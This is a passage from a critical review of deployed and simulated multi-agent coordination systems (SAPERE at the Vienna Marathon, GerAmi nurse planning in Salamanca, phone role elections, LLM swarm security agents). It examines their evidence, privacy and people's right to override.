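The local rules set the limits. Every device runs the same eco-laws, and an agent may change only its own descriptions. This prevents tampering but does little for privacy, because once two descriptions bond, each agent can read all of the other's description, including items it did not ask for. If a phone publishes its owner's location and interests in one description, an agent that asks about the interests also learns the location. Spreading leaves copies on other people's devices, and the decay rule applies only to descriptions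 that specify a decay time. A designer could make short lifetimes and hop limits compulsory. On a square grid where each device has four neighbours, a ten-hop limit lets a description reach 220 other devices, and a three-hop limit only 24.

The eco-laws alone would not keep ten heaters under 60 kW either. The aggregation rule handles calculations in which duplicates don't matter. The minimum temperature stays the same if the coldest room's reading arrives by two routes, but a simple sum counts a heater's 10 kW twice if it arrives twice. The agents would need extra code to work out the total.

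The project ran its largest test live at the 2013 Vienna City Marathon. Runners and spectators installed an app that turned 5,192 phones into SAPERE nodes, alongside seven public displays. The devices exchanged 594,702 messages, and up to 548 people used the service at once in the finish area. The app gave people information suited to their location and interests and helped them find others like themselves. The displays also estimated crowd density for the organisers and security staff.

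These figures show that the network ran in a real crowd, which has not been shown for most designs in this field, but they do not show how well it worked. Zambonelli and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary app connected to a central server, and no check of the density estimates against an actual count. The race usually draws about 200,000 spectators, so there was at most one phone with the app for every 39 spectators.

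They conclude that the marathon and other applications helped to verify SAPERE's effectiveness, but want more practical experience before judging its advantages over older methods. They write that unpredictable behaviour may be acceptable for spreading unimportant news, but not for rescue robots that must search every part of a building. For such cases they want tools that adjust the coordination rules when the system heads towards a bad state, and they suggest starting from work on norms and electronic institutions. So even these advocates of emergent coordination see a need for supervision and written rules.

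### Planning nurses' days in Salamanca

*GerAmi* (Corchado, Bajo and Abraham, 2008) describes a system of agents that a group at the University of Salamanca tested in a residence for people with Alzheimer's disease. Thirty patients and their nurses wore bracelets with radio tags, and 42 readers above the doors tracked them. Each patient had an agent that monitored their location and care, and each nurse had a planning agent on a handheld computer. A manager agent assigned patients to nurses and controlled locks and alarms.

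To plan a nurse's day, the agent looks up past days with similar tasks and combines their plans. It favours a plan with many close alternatives, because the nurse can then switch to one of them if a patient falls ill or a visitor stays too long. The nurse reviews the plan before it goes into effect.

*Intelligent environment for monitoring Alzheimer patients, agent technology for health care* (Corchado, Bajo and colleagues, 2007) gives a worked example of a planning agent that has to ensure that every assigned patient gets care and that no nurse works more than eight hours. When a patient had a crisis during one nurse's shift and needed the doctor, the agent moved that patient's tasks to the end of the day.

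| Task | First plan (minutes) | Revised plan (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Toilet, wash and breakfast for patient 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Rehabilitation for patients 4 and 5 | 90, as one entry | 180, as two entries |
| Rehabilitation for patient 6 | 90 | 90 |
| Health checks for patients 5 and 6 | 120 | 120 |
| Wash for patient 5 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **410** | **500** |

Corchado and colleagues present this as a successful change of plan, but 500 minutes is 8 hours 20 minutes, which is over the limit. If the single rehabilitation entry in the first plan meant 90 minutes for each patient, that plan was over the limit too. The times are the longest on record for each kind of task, so the nurse may well have finished sooner. Still, a planner that enforced its own limit should have rejected the 500-minute plan. A result checker like the Augsburg group's could have caught the problem by adding up nine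 numbers.

The measured results are a nurse's average minutes per day on indirect tasks, which do not require the nurse to attend to a patient throughout.

| Indirect task | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patients | 167 | 105 |
| Reports | 48 | 40 |
| Visits | 73 | 45 |
| Other | 82 | 60 |
| **Total** | **370** | **250** |

A fall of about a third is large, and it's plausible that nurses spent less time monitoring patients once a screen showed where everyone was. The live trial lasted about three months and compared the results with those from the same residence beforehand. Without a second residence as a control, some of the change could have come from the staff training or from differences between the patients in the two periods. The 2007 and 2008 papers print identical figures but date them a year apart, one to the winter of 2005–06 and the other to 2006–07, so they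 should count as one trial.

Whether the patients benefited is less clear. Corchado and colleagues report that nurses spent more time on direct care, but their before-and-after figures cover only indirect tasks. They also report that fewer nurses were on duty at any one time. If the residence used the saved hours to roster fewer nurses, patients may not have received more attention.

The claim that the planner learned is also weak. Interruptions fell from nine a day after ten plans to seven a day after a hundred, a drop of 22%, although both papers report 30%. The nurses were gaining experience with the system over the same period, which alone could have reduced the interruptions.

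Tapia, Rodríguez and Corchado describe a later version in *A Distributed Ambient Intelligence Based Multi-Agent System for Alzheimer Health Care*. In the previous release, agents on the handheld computers repeatedly lost their connection and crashed, which made their functions unavailable to other agents. The new version moved planning and other heavy work into shared services that any agent could call. The group adopted it in June 2007 and tested it with 50 patients and 12 nurses. It did slightly better than the previous release on indirect tasks, and between 13:00 and 15:00 there were five fewer nurses on duty than before the residence had any such system.

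The system also detected almost twice as many unauthorised entries to restricted areas. Tapia and colleagues reasonably infer that staff had missed many of them before. The figure measures detection, so it doesn't show how well the locks prevent unauthorised entry.

One of GerAmi's better safeguards was simply to raise an alarm and print the plans that nurses and doctors needed for the day if the central server failed. Like the fixed timetable behind Lucerne's traffic signals, the printout let people carry on without the agents.

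### Phones that elect one another

Unlike the traffic trials, some current designs for phones and other everyday devices use written roles. In *Self-Organizing Interaction Spaces* (Malhotra, 2025), the designer writes a file of groups, roles and requirements, and the devices decide among themselves which of them fills each role.

The main example is a group of passengers' phones that track a bus. Some phones report its position, a role that requires GPS and at least 30% battery. Others record sudden braking and acceleration. One phone, the aggregator, collects the readings and sends a summary to a server. A phone detects that it is on a bus from its own movement and the bus's Wi-Fi signal strength.

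The phones hold an election when a role falls vacant, when its holder resigns, or when another phone is clearly better suited. To challenge, a phone needs a fitness score of at least δ times the score the holder had when elected, where δ is greater than 1. If fitness is battery level, δ is 1.2 and the holder was elected with 60%, a challenger needs 72%. Without this margin, two phones with similar batteries could keep taking the role from each other. An election to fill a vacancy among ten eligible phones takes 90 messages if they can only message one another individually, or ten if they can broadcast.

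Malhotra tested the design only in simulation, on buses carrying 2 to 10 phones, and compared it with a system in which every phone reported straight to the server. The tests measured the number of requests to the server and how well requests worked over an unreliable connection. The number of requests should fall almost by design, since one phone now reports for the rest. Malhotra concludes that the framework also reduces delay, but neither measure captures delay.

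The limits are in the written file. The minimum battery levels protect the phone's owner, but privacy gets less protection. The phone detects the bus ride automatically to save passengers from having to start the app, so they may not notice when they begin sharing their location.

### Language models that follow trails

Jamshidi, Fung and colleagues (2026) use LLM agents to look for attacks on a city's connected devices. In their design, which they present in *Swarm-Driven Multi-Agent Reasoning for Smart City Security*, four agents each examine one kind of evidence, such as unusual logins or the order of events. A fifth combines their findings. The agents then settle on an explanation by a method based on ant trails. Each explanation has a strength *P*, which changes in every round:

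new P = (1 − ρ)P + ηΦ − μΨ.

Here Φ is the agents' support, weighted by their confidence and evidence, and Ψ is a penalty for disagreement. ρ is the share that evaporates, while η and μ set how much support and disagreement count. If the strongest explanation passes a threshold, the system picks a response from a list that the city's policies allow. The designer uses this list to limit what the agents can do.

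Jamshidi and colleagues ran the system 500 times on a benchmark dataset of network and device activity, not in a live city. The strongest explanation led the next by an average of 2.08, compared with 1.28 when agents took a majority vote. But a wide lead shows only that the agents clearly favour one explanation, which can still be wrong. Reid and colleagues' figures on language models that give the same wrong answer are a reason to worry about this.

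Trails can also turn small leads into a large one. With 10% evaporation, an explanation that gains 0.2 more than its rival each round ends up about 2 ahead.

The system took 8.4 seconds on average and 57 seconds at worst. This is fast enough to investigate an attack that unfolds over hours, but too slow to stop seven heaters from overloading a supply. The score for choosing a response covers damage, delay and running costs, but has no separate term for the effect on people who depend on a device the system might shut off.

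### Few systems have left the laboratory

O'Hare, Collier and colleagues, in *Embedding Agents within Ambient Intelligent Applications*, observed that nobody could buy pervasive computing applications off the shelf. The applications remained laboratory prototypes, they said, partly because of security and privacy problems. Single devices are now on the market. The smart thermostats in Lee and Zhang's New York data were ordinary products, but each served only its own home.

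Systems that coordinate many devices are harder to find outside the laboratory. Zambonelli (2015) noted in *Engineering Self-organizing Urban Superorganisms* that most smart-city projects collected and analysed data, and only a few tried to act on the city. One exception, in Santander, Spain, directed drivers towards areas with free parking.

Of the systems described here, only SAPERE and the Salamanca group's have run among the people they were meant to serve. In every case, the people who built the system also reported the results. No live trial compared the agents with a simpler system doing the same job, so the published figures don't show how much the agents themselves contributed. The Salamanca residence, for example, might have saved just as much time with door readers and a screen showing where each patient was, without any planning agents.

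Short trials also provide little evidence about rare failures. A three-month trial with 30 patients covers about 2,700 patient-days, so even if no serious failure occurred, it could not rule out a rate of one per 900 patient-days. In a residence with 60 patients, that rate would mean one failure about every two weeks.

These trials also don't show how people behave once the novelty wears off. Residents may learn to ignore an agent's advice, or override the agent so often that it no longer coordinates anything. To find out, researchers would have to run a trial for years and count the overrides.

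### The right to override

Designers have to decide who can override the system. In GerAmi it was the nurse, who reviewed each plan. The patients' agents pursued goals from the doctors' treatment plans, and Corchado and colleagues describe no way for a patient to decline a task or stop the tracking. Dementia makes consent difficult, but relatives or a guardian could have held the right to refuse on the patient's behalf.

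Malhotra's design handles withdrawal better. When a phone's owner closes the app, the phone resigns its role and calls an election before it leaves, so the group can carry on without it. The software treats a person's refusal as an ordinary event, not a fault. Ghoroghi's proposal for buildings lets people appeal to human adjudicators, but an appeal is too slow for someone in a freezing room.

With ten heaters on one supply, an override must not break the 60 kW limit. Turning a heater off is always safe for the supply, but turning one on could exceed the limit. A designer could guarantee every room its equal share of 6 kW at the press of a button and let the agents lend out whatever the rooms are not using. If six rooms are drawing 10 kW each and someone in a seventh presses the button, the six must each drop to 9 kW before the seventh heater starts.

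The rooms should also reveal as little as possible about the people in them. In the MOISE+ version of this example, each room reported whether anyone was using it, and a log of those reports would show when people were out. A room could instead request a number of kilowatts without giving a reason. Anyone who watched the requests for a few weeks could still guess a lot, so the system should delete them once it has shared out the power.

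A button for each room doesn't help two people who share a room and disagree about the temperature. The designer can give priority to whoever pressed the button most recently, or to one named person, but no heater setting will satisfy them both.
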